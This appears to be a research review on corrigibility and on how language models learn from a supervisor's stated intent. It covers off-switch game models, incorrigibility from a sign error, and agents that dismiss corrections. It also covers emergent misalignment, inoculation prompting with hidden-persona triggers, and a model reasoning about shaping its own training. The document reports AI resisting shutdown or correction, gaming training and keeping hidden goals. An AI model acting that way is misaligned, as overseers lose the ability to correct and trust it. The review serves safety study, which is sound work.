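Disobeying an order to shut down is especially serious, because shutdown is how people would stop a robot that had gone wrong in other ways. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have an incentive to leave its off switch working. The robot has an action in mind but is unsure how much the person would value it. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or press the switch.

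Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, a rational person will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot does better by waiting because it learns from the person's decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

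People also make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 8 × (1 − e) − 4e, which falls below 4 when e exceeds one third. The table shows how this limit changes with the robot's confidence and the stakes.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value if good | Value if bad | Human error rate above which the robot prefers to act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
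| 80% | 10 | −20 | 33% |
| 99% | 10 | −20 | 2% |
| 99% | 10 | −500 | 34% |

A robot that is 99% confident will bypass a person who errs more than 2% of the time, unless a bad outcome would be very harmful. This is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot will also bypass the person when its 99% confidence is misplaced. The researchers warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

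They also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

σ² × (the person's responsiveness) − |μ| × (the probability that the person overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is how quickly, on average, the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. Greater uncertainty strengthens the first term, while a strong opinion in either direction strengthens the second. A designer could keep the robot deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but it would then choose worse actions, and the loss grows with the number of options it has. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that if the person is not fully rational, a robot that estimates preferences from what the person communicates will keep its off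 switch only if it is uncertain.

### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that a single programming mistake can remove this incentive. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models in which a robot tries to satisfy preferences that only the person knows. In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the robot calculates the value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

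The robot can learn about θ from the person's orders, but a faulty robot prefers the risky path for both values of θ, so it takes that path whatever the person orders. A shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats it as more evidence about θ and still expects at least 2 from carrying on. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and these cases lower the average result by 2.5 points. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well the person plays.

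The theorems about deference assume that a robot's beliefs about the person's preferences are correct given the evidence, so they don't cover this robot. It was uncertain about θ but did not doubt the formula that contained it.

Carey's example also shows how hard it is to fix this by adjusting rewards. If programmers give the robot a large reward for shutting down, it will shut down even when it works properly. If they make shutdown worth exactly as much as carrying on, the faulty robot will avoid the off switch whenever doing so brings even a slight gain. A hard-coded rule that the robot always obeys a shutdown command works better. The person orders the safe path, then orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one, and earns 0.9 on average. But this fails if the robot can find a route on which the command never reaches it.

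The check that Milli and colleagues proposed can also fail. Carey imagines a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly during the trial period, so it passes the check, but then it performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown commands.

Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system even when the system's beliefs and goals are badly wrong. The system would also need a reason to keep the module in place, which is harder to provide. For a language model running as an agent, the nearest equivalent is probably software outside the model that can stop it or withdraw its permissions.

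### Fully updated deference

Even if the programmers make no such mistake and the system starts out uncertain in the right way, it might stop deferring once it has learned enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised this problem, which is known as fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the problem and prints an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game.

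An AI system might narrow down what people want to two equally likely possibilities. If it picks one and acts, the expected result is half of the possible value. If it lets people switch it off and pursue their own goals, the expected result might be 80%. But if it avoids being switched off, studies people until it knows which possibility is right, and then acts, the expected result might be nearly 100%. Uncertainty gives the system a reason to learn from people, but it can do that without letting them stop it.

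This would be harmless if the system ended up with the right goal. But if neither possibility is what people want, the system will become confident in something false. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it has no reason to defer, and a system that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown earlier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted a version of this problem in 2016. In their game, the robot learns only from the person's decision, and they warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

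Russell replied that a sensible prior would never rule out what people actually want, so the system should not become certain of something false. He also argued that people might object to the system continuing to observe, for example because it uses scarce resources, so the system should ask permission for that too unless observing is sure to be harmless. Finally, he argued that if the system's final goal differed so slightly from the true one that people still got 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably be much better off than through their own efforts.

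Yudkowsky answered that a system stops investigating when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also expects any rule we currently know how to write for learning human values to settle on something far from them. Although a system with a perfect rule would never need correcting, a system whose rule had one faulty line would not let anyone fix that line.

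Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an AI system could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. Carey's sign error and the robot with missing features show that this is possible, but not how likely it is for a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Such a system would at least have the concepts needed to describe what people want.

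Deference can come from training rather than uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which extends the off-switch game to many steps, the agent learns from rewards when to act alone and when to ask. Because its willingness to ask depends on those rewards, the agent may keep asking even as it learns more about people. But errors in the rewards could teach it to ask too seldom.

### When corrections look like mistakes

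The calculation that lets a learner discount its supervisor's errors can also make the learner impossible to correct if its model of the supervisor is wrong. The agent that deletes stale files is again an example. Its overseers mark every deletion as wrong because they want the files kept, but the agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 against that explanation.

Suppose first that the agent favors the explanation that the overseers make random slips, which would lead them to mark 10% of harmless deletions as wrong. Each mark is then ten times as likely if they want the files kept as it is if they are slipping. After two marks, the two explanations are about equally likely, and after three the agent is about 91% sure that it should stop.

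Now suppose the agent's preferred explanation is that the overseers are overcautious, and would mark every deletion as wrong even though deleting the files serves their own goals. Both explanations predict every mark with certainty, so the marks provide no evidence for one over the other. After a thousand marks, the odds are still 99 to 1, and the agent classifies every correction as an error.

This agent is trying to work out what its overseers intend, as in the inference reading, but it ignores them as completely as an agent that follows only its prior. Knowing more about human biases may even make an agent harder to correct. The agent that expected only random slips had a cruder view of people, and three marks were enough to correct it.

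The overseers need to provide evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. They could point to a deleted file that an auditor later asked for, or approve some deletions and reject others for a stated reason. Habitual caution would be less likely to produce either. But an agent that expects people to invent reasons for their habits would discount their stated reasons too, and the overseers might not know that it expects this.

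### The case for autonomy

A learner that followed every signal would copy its supervisors' mistakes, and human supervisors make many, as Zhu and Kang found in their database examples. A student that learned to write correct queries despite these mistakes would be more useful than one that copied them, and its users would presumably want it to disregard the errors.

Sometimes the learner also knows things that the supervisor doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is meant for. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each, and not running it is worth zero.

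| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks but can't tell the person which code it has. The person should then refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2, which gives an expected value of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The assistant does better if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. Even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant shares their goals, under the best policy the assistant acts without asking half the time.

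Garber and colleagues proved that if one party knows everything the other knows, it can safely make the decision alone. This result supports letting an AI system decide for itself when it knows more than its supervisor about a question of fact, such as the sum of two numbers. It gives less support when the supervisor determines what the right answer is, because the supervisor then has information the system lacks.

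It also supports sharing information. If the assistant could tell the person which code it has, the person would run it only when it matched the computer, for an expected value of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. That is better than acting alone, and the person keeps the final decision. But Garber and colleagues found that in some games, allowing a little communication, or giving the person more information but not all of it, means the assistant defers less often under the best policy.

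## Do models respond to the intent stated in their training data?

A model that learns from its supervisor's intent should learn different things from the same answer, depending on why the supervisor gave it. Researchers can test this by keeping the training answers fixed and changing only the purpose stated in the prompt.

### The same insecure code for two purposes

The best-known comparison comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. The user hadn't asked for the flaws, and the assistant didn't mention them. Afterwards the model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. About 20% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, were harmful, deceptive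 or extreme. The researchers called this spread from a narrow task "emergent misalignment".

They also made a control dataset with the same flawed code, but had the user ask for insecure code and give a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure programming. The wording of these requests varied across examples. A second control kept the original requests but paired them with secure code. Neither control produced broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for flawed code explains the assistant's answer without any malice on its part.

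*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that students trained on insecure code with a stated teaching purpose produced insecure code about as often as students trained on the covert version. The stated purpose therefore didn't stop the students from copying the answers, but it did change what else they learned from them. A model that learned only from the answers would have turned out the same after training on either dataset.

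Later tests complicated this result. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on the teaching data again and asked the same open-ended questions with and without added context. In the added context, the user claimed to be preparing materials for a class and said the request was for legitimate purposes only, much as in the training data. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, with the original result for covert code in the first row.

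| Model and training data | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, covert insecure code | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code for teaching | Near zero | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, secure code | Near zero | Near zero |

When the class-preparation wording surrounded a question about gender roles, a GPT-4.1 model trained on the teaching data answered that women belong in the kitchen. Tan and colleagues saw something similar with the system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". Models trained on the teaching data gave some misaligned answers with this prompt, while the original model gave none.

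A mention of teaching made GPT-4.1 sexist, which should not have happened if it had learned that the flaws were there to help students. It seems to have learned partly to associate bad behaviour with classrooms. But GPT-4o hardly showed the effect. Its rate was 0.3%, compared with 65% for covert code. Even allowing for differences between the two sets of prompts, the gap is so large that the stated purpose must have made a large difference to that model.

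### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In October 2025, two groups (Tan and colleagues; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues) turned this kind of control into a training method that both called inoculation prompting. The method is for data that teaches something useful along with something unwanted.

1. The developer adds an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaves the answers as they are.
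2. The student trains on the altered prompts in the usual way.
3. The developer removes the instruction before using the student.

Tan and colleagues first tested harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals, although none of the training answers was in English. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it answered in ordinary lower-case Spanish.

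Tan and colleagues then added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the covert insecure code dataset. Broad misalignment almost disappeared, but the model still wrote insecure code. The same prompt also worked on a dataset of solutions that game their tests, and on a third dataset in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These tastes aren't malicious, but training on them had also produced some emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceived malign intent in the data and that the prompt explained it away. Alternatively, the prompt may not need to describe the data accurately to work.

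In tests on smaller open models, Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding its expected output, and the model learned to cheat in the same way on new problems. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on the visible test, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems properly. With two of the four prompts they tried, it solved more problems than before training, even though every program in its training data hard-coded the expected output.

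Another of their experiments is closer to a supervisor accidentally teaching the wrong lesson. In the training data, a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the assistant praises the user and confirms the answer. The user is always right, so the assistant's replies contain no mistakes, but Gemma 2B learned from them to agree with wrong answers too. The researchers reduced this by adding a note to the training prompts saying the user's solution was correct. The note gave a reason for agreeing that wouldn't apply when a user was wrong. A student that inferred its supervisor's intent should benefit from such a note, so this result fits the inference reading well.

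The content of the added instruction matters. Wichers and colleagues got much worse results from irrelevant instructions such as "Answer in English". Tan and colleagues found that a prompt telling the model that its code often contained a subtle error reduced misalignment, while a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the error did not. The benefit therefore can't come just from using different prompts in training and testing.

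According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has begun to use the method in training Claude. They also cite a 2025 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a realistic reinforcement learning set-up.

### Explained answers cause smaller updates

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the training answers less surprising. Suppose a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1%. Its loss on that word is about 4.6, and training pushes up the word's score with a strength of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If the instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.1 and the strength to 0.10. The instruction doesn't make capital letters any more likely, so the model still learns to use them at full strength.

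If this is right, the instructions that most strongly elicit the unwanted behaviour before training should work best as inoculations. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the strength of elicitation and the effectiveness of inoculation in four of the five cases they examined. In the fifth, none of their prompts made Qwen2-7B cheat before training, possibly because the model hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Prompts therefore couldn't be chosen this way, although some of them still worked as inoculations.

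This mechanism affects corrections as well as errors. The prompt suppressed speaking Spanish, which isn't a mistake, just as it suppressed malice. Suppose a supervisor wants to teach a student to round half to even, and writes "ties go to the even number" in every training prompt. When asked to round 2.5, the student can already follow that instruction, so it gives the answer 2 a high probability and its weights barely change. If a later user asks it to round 2.5 without mentioning the rule, it may well answer 3. The label 2 without the instruction would have been more surprising, and so might have taught the rule more effectively.

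This result would satisfy a supervisor who wanted the rule only for one ledger, but not one who meant it as a general correction. To respect that difference, the student would have to learn from a statement about where the rule applies. The experiments with Spanish and insecure code don't test whether models do this, because their prompts only ask for a behaviour.

### Sensitivity to single words

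Small changes in wording can greatly affect how well an inoculation works. In Tan and colleagues' tests with insecure code, prompts containing the word "malicious" reduced misalignment to nearly zero, while "You are evil" had much less effect. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made their model less likely to agree with wrong answers, but that replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

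Some of this could reflect differences in meaning. "Malice" implies a wish to do harm, so it may describe covert security flaws better than "evil" does. Responding as if something is correct might mean only saying that it is, while behaving as if it is correct suggests accepting it.

Another of Tan and colleagues' results is harder to interpret. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second copy trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%, even though the lists never mentioned animals. Telling the second copy during training that it hated owls prevented the increase, but telling it that it loved birds did not. Loving birds would explain an owl lover's data much better than hating owls would, so the word "owl" itself seems to have prevented the increase. But nobody can see a purpose in a list of random-looking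 numbers, so this result may be weak evidence about how models learn from ordinary demonstrations.

### The behaviour returns under related prompts

Inoculation hides some of the unwanted behaviour without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on covert insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, then tested it with other system prompts. Harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers, but did not produce them in the original model or in one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that even "You write secure code" could bring back misaligned answers.

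Dubiński and colleagues found a more striking case in a dataset built to give a model a hidden persona. It contained about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 distinctively formatted questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. Models trained without inoculation gave Hitler's name 31% of the time when asked for their own in that format. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten said Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the training prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%.

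Instructions with the opposite meaning also revived the persona. It appeared at substantial rates under "Never adopt any unexpected characters" and "When roleplaying, be funny!", although the rate for the second prompt ranged from 0% to 90% between training runs. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might, worked much better, and the persona came back only under very similar prompts. The researchers therefore treat these results as examples of what can happen, not as a general pattern.

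*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also found that inoculated behaviour returns when a prompt negates the training prompt, copies its structure or shares its keywords.

How often the trained model gives misaligned answers depends partly on who wrote the training answers. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the training prompt asked for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. GPT-4.1 trained on wrong answers written by another model gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of the open-ended questions when given that prompt again. When it trained on wrong answers it had written itself, the rate was 11.6%, and prompts that were similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer had any effect. A model's own answers to an instruction probably fit that instruction better, so training has less to change.

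They also trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's wrong answers together with its reasoning traces, which could state that the user wanted a wrong answer. Under the original training prompt, 3.1% of the student's answers were misaligned, compared with 18.4% after training on answers written without reasoning. When they deleted the reasoning and trained on only the final answers, the rate was 6.3%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the student reading why the answers were wrong.

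### A marker with an invented meaning

An English prompt has many associations, which could explain why related prompts revive the behaviour. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this by adding a new token with no prior meaning to the vocabulary of the 120-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. Before any fine-tuning, they taught the model what the token meant by training it on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents. These documents described AI systems that behave unsafely in a special "quarantine" mode, for research purposes, and normally elsewhere.

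Next they fine-tuned the model on harmful advice about medicine, money and extreme sports, with the marker in every system prompt. When they removed the marker, 21% of the model's answers to new questions on these subjects were still misaligned, as were 17% of its answers on a range of other tests. The figures were 49% and 41% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but never trained on the documents. A stated context can therefore limit what a model learns, provided that the model has already learned what the context means.

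To test whether the documents' content mattered, the researchers wrote three other sets. In two, the marker made an AI talk constantly about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, and in the third it had no effect. After the same fine-tuning on harmful advice, documents about unsafe behaviour reduced misalignment by an average of 31.5 percentage points on new advice questions and 20.25 points on the other tests, compared with 9.33 and 13.33 points for the three irrelevant sets. Much of the reduction on the other tests apparently came from having a special mode at all.

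What the documents said seemed to matter more in reinforcement learning, where the model earned rewards for giving dangerous advice. With documents covering several kinds of unsafe behaviour, misalignment stayed close to zero in every run when the marker was absent. With the three irrelevant sets, misalignment often spread to ordinary prompts. The model trained on documents describing a marker that changed nothing behaved almost identically with and without it, as those documents implied.

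But even a made-up word didn't fully confine the behavior. After fine-tuning a model on harmful advice, O'Brien and colleagues tested it with system prompts that placed it in a mode described in ordinary English. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| System prompt | New questions on the trained subjects | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
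| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

Before fine-tuning, all four prompts had given rates of 0% and 2%. The word "quarantine" had the largest effect although it wasn't the marker, so the model had probably connected the marker with the idea the documents described. However, the three prompts share the phrase "in … mode" with some of the training prompts. A prompt such as "in friendly mode" would have helped show how much of the effect came from that phrase alone.

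In the hardest test, O'Brien and colleagues took three models that had learned to give dangerous advice through reinforcement learning and told them that they were not in the marked mode. One was misaligned on both sets of questions. Another still gave risky advice but did better on the broader questions, and the third improved on both sets. All three still gave some misaligned answers. The researchers conclude that the boundary depends more on the marker's presence than on what the sentence means.

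### Intent or context?

These experiments show that what a model learns doesn't depend only on the answers it copies. Changing the stated purpose changes what the model learns, while irrelevant text has little or no effect. The inference reading requires this result, but a model could also behave this way by associating a behaviour with the contexts in which it appeared.

Two experiments show that nobody needs to state a purpose at all. Tan and colleagues first trained a Qwen model to speak Spanish whenever its system prompt was "You are Bob". They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers with the same prompt, and "You are Bob" worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish in keeping the Spanish from spreading. A name explains nothing about why a supervisor might want Spanish. It only leads the model to expect it. (The equivalent prompt for capital letters, "You are Alice",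 had a weaker effect.)

Riché and colleagues used an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, instead of a prompt. They trained it to produce the unwanted behaviour, kept it attached and fixed while training a second adapter on the mixed data, and then removed the first. Across nine set-ups, this method was at least comparable with inoculation prompting at separating the wanted trait from the unwanted one, though the uncertainty was large. It also created fewer surprising triggers. In each case the unwanted behaviour was already likely during training, so the model had less to learn.

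The revival under opposite prompts also supports association, but it is not decisive. It shows how a trained model reacts to a later instruction, which is only indirect evidence of what the model worked out from its training data. A model could have used the supervisor's purpose during training and still handle negation badly afterwards, especially when none of its training prompts contained a negated version.

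On balance, the evidence suggests that models use a stated purpose mainly as a clue to which answers are likely. The clearest exception is the note saying that the user's solution was correct, which seems to have changed why a model learned to agree with the user. But that result comes from a 2-billion-parameter model on one kind of problem, and rewording the note greatly weakened the effect.

None of these studies presents the same demonstration as an accident in one run and as a deliberate lesson in another. The teaching control is the closest, but it compares flaws that the user requested with flaws that the assistant concealed, and neither kind is an accidental error by a supervisor. Tan and colleagues' prompt about subtle errors doesn't specify whether the errors are deliberate. These results therefore can't show whether a student would discard an answer labelled as an accident but adopt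 the same answer when it is labelled as a correction.

### Reasoning about what training rewards

Some recent models do reason explicitly about their training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes examples from GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Højmark and Newman, who work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, came across the examples while reading transcripts of standard tests. The model occasionally considered that training might reinforce whatever it did, and that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later, although nothing in those tests mentioned training or future models.

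Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning". In their examples, GLM-5.3 seems to have believed that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. These examples are closer to the inference reading than anything in the fine-tuning experiments, because the model reasoned about what its developers intended and chose an action on that basis.

Acting on what it thinks its developers intend could make a model robust to a faulty reward. Suppose a grader mistakenly rewards an agent for deleting files that its developers want to keep. An agent that recognises the mistake might refuse to delete them so that training can't reinforce the habit. But if the developers deliberately reward deletion and the agent wrongly thinks they don't mean it, the same reasoning would lead it to refuse. Training then couldn't correct the agent, because it would never delete a file and so never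 earn the reward. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use such reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals for later.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming" rather than concern for the developers' wishes. In metagaming, a model thinks beyond the task itself, about how the test or training task works and what it rewards.

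A model can also be wrong about what its supervisor expects. OpenAI gives the example of a test in which the model should refuse dangerous instructions. The model may realise that the test is about alignment and still conclude that it should follow every instruction to score well.

A model that correctly infers what training rewards may still not serve its supervisor's intent. For example, a student model asked to round 2.5 might infer that its supervisor meant 3, but answer 2 because the answer key has 2 and matching it earns the reward. A model that copied the error without inferring the intent would give the same answer.

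## Do models accept corrections that contradict what they already believe?

A student that infers its supervisor's intent should accept a correction even when its prior is strong, provided the supervisor makes clear that the correction is deliberate. If the student is insensitive to intent, such corrections should fail, most often where the prior is strongest. Some resistance is consistent with both explanations, because a Bayesian learner also discounts a doubtful signal. Tests are therefore most informative when they leave little doubt about what the supervisor wants.

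### Reversed labels and redefined symbols

In an early test, described in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) showed models 16 labeled examples of each of two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and asked them to label a new one. One version reversed the labels, so every positive example was labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive". The researchers scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that fully adopted the reversal would score close to 0%, and one that followed its prior would keep its usual score.

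OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy with ordinary labels and 22.5% with reversed ones. Each question had two possible answers, so the model followed the reversal 77.5% of the time. The older GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. The larger and newer models presumably had stronger priors about what "negative" means, yet they reversed it more often.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes two tasks that gave the opposite result. Both come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In "Resisting Correction", the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copied the mistake, and larger ones more often corrected it. In "Redefine", the prompt says "Redefine π as 462" and asks for the first digit of π. In every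 series of models, the largest did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the series the largest did no better than chance. People who checked a sample of each task agreed with all the intended answers, so the instructions were clear enough.

The results differ because a larger model has a stronger prior but is also better at learning a pattern from its prompt. The reversed-label test gave it 32 examples that all contradicted its prior, while Redefine gives one instruction and no examples. Resisting Correction includes examples, but they are ordinary sentences that look the same whether copied exactly or corrected, so they don't show the model which to do. Small models may also have done well at Redefine because a model that has barely learned π can get 4 just by copying the nearest number.

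*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) supports this explanation. When the prompt included one demonstration of the task, performance on every one of the contest's tasks either stayed flat or recovered in the largest models, instead of declining steadily with model size.

Training also affects how readily a model follows reversed labels. With every label reversed, Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31% against the original labels, but the Flan-PaLM versions, which Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions, never scored below chance. Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", so it could learn a new mapping from examples, but it did not learn to use "negative" to mean positive. Not all instruction-trained models behave this way, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-trained and did follow reversed labels.

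Further training can restore a model's ability to follow labels that contradict its prior. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on examples labeled with arbitrary symbols. On some datasets, these models then followed reversed labels much more often than chance, although their training had included no reversed labels. How readily a model overrides its prior therefore depends partly on its training.

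Small models still have difficulty accepting corrections that contradict what they already believe. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that their answers matched reversed sentiment labels 51.6% of the time on one dataset and 52.6% on another, which is about chance.

### Conditions that models treat as typos

More recent models have the same difficulty with altered versions of famous problems. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed competition problems and classic puzzles so that the well-known solution no longer worked. For example, in the puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence, a pair of rabbits breeds every month. The researchers made the rabbits "permanently infertile", so their number should never change. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporary infertility and gave the Fibonacci sequence anyway. Another puzzle included a statement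 that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

In the second case, the model did consider what the user meant, as the inference reading describes, but its strong prior led it to the wrong conclusion.

Jang and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which does not. They used another model to judge whether the start of each answer took the altered condition into account.

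| Test and model | Noticed the condition | Correct, if it noticed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered AIME, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 75.6% | 59.1% | 45.8% |
| Altered AIME, QwQ-32B | 81.8% | 49.2% | 42.5% |
| Altered MATH-500, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 70.4% | 56.0% | 40.9% |
| Altered MATH-500, QwQ-32B | 71.4% | 47.6% | 34.8% |

The reasoning model noticed the condition at least as often, but was less likely to reach the right answer when it did. But the tests have only 34 and 50 problems, and the margins of error overlap. Some failures may also be ordinary mistakes on unfamiliar problems. Testing equally difficult problems with no famous original would help separate these mistakes from failures caused by habit.

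The reasoning traces give more direct evidence of habit. Jang and colleagues measured whether each paragraph of a trace was closer to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one. In wrong answers, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on. Accuracy hardly changed until this share reached about 40%, then fell sharply. Longer reasoning seems to have given these models more chances to return to the familiar problem.

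### Accurate feedback on wrong answers

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use explanations of their mistakes. A model answered a question, and if it was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the error and the model tried again, up to ten times. GPT-4.1 mini could see the correct answer and, for some tests, a full solution, but the researchers hid the final answer from the model being tested.

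Models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers estimated the score each model would have reached if it had made full use of the feedback. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below that level on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. o4-mini then sorted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's remaining errors by cause, and people who checked a sample agreed with its classifications 96% of the time. On four tests, 62.8% to 100% of these errors came from the model failing to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the others came from flaws in the feedback.

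Jiang and colleagues call this failure "feedback resistance", but a model can fail this way even when it accepts the correction. It may agree that its third step is wrong and still be unable to find the right one. One of the 100% figures is for AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so it may describe just a few failures.

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to tell resistance from inability. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, a model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt even if it knew nothing about the subject. But models often returned to the same one or two rejected options. Jiang and colleagues got better results on several tests when they sampled 25 answers and chose one the model hadn't tried. Some of the failures therefore came from repeating rejected answers, as we would expect from a model that follows its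 prior.

Detailed feedback still helped a great deal. With it, Llama-4-Maverick, a large Meta model, eventually solved 73.3% of the AIME problems, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. A model that completely ignored its supervisor would have gained nothing from the extra detail.

The researchers also used five-digit multiplication problems to test whether confident models resist correction more. They measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its first answer. Confidence predicted neither the final accuracy nor the improvement. This is only weak evidence against the insensitivity reading, because a model is unlikely to have a strong belief about the product of 78,934 and 62,851 before working it out, and the average probability partly reflects how predictable the wording is.

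In another of their tests, the feedback did contradict a habit. The models had to multiply ordinary decimal numbers by the rules of hexadecimal arithmetic, which counts in sixteens. No model solved more than 20% of these problems after ten rounds, while both versions of Claude 3.7 became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication. GPT-4.1 mini, which gave the feedback, also found the hexadecimal problems difficult, so its feedback was worse, but the models still fell short of what that feedback made possible.

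### Training false facts into a model

A supervisor can also try to change what a model believes through training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents that treat a false claim as true. Although the claims are false, they count as deliberate corrections because the researchers wanted the models to adopt them.

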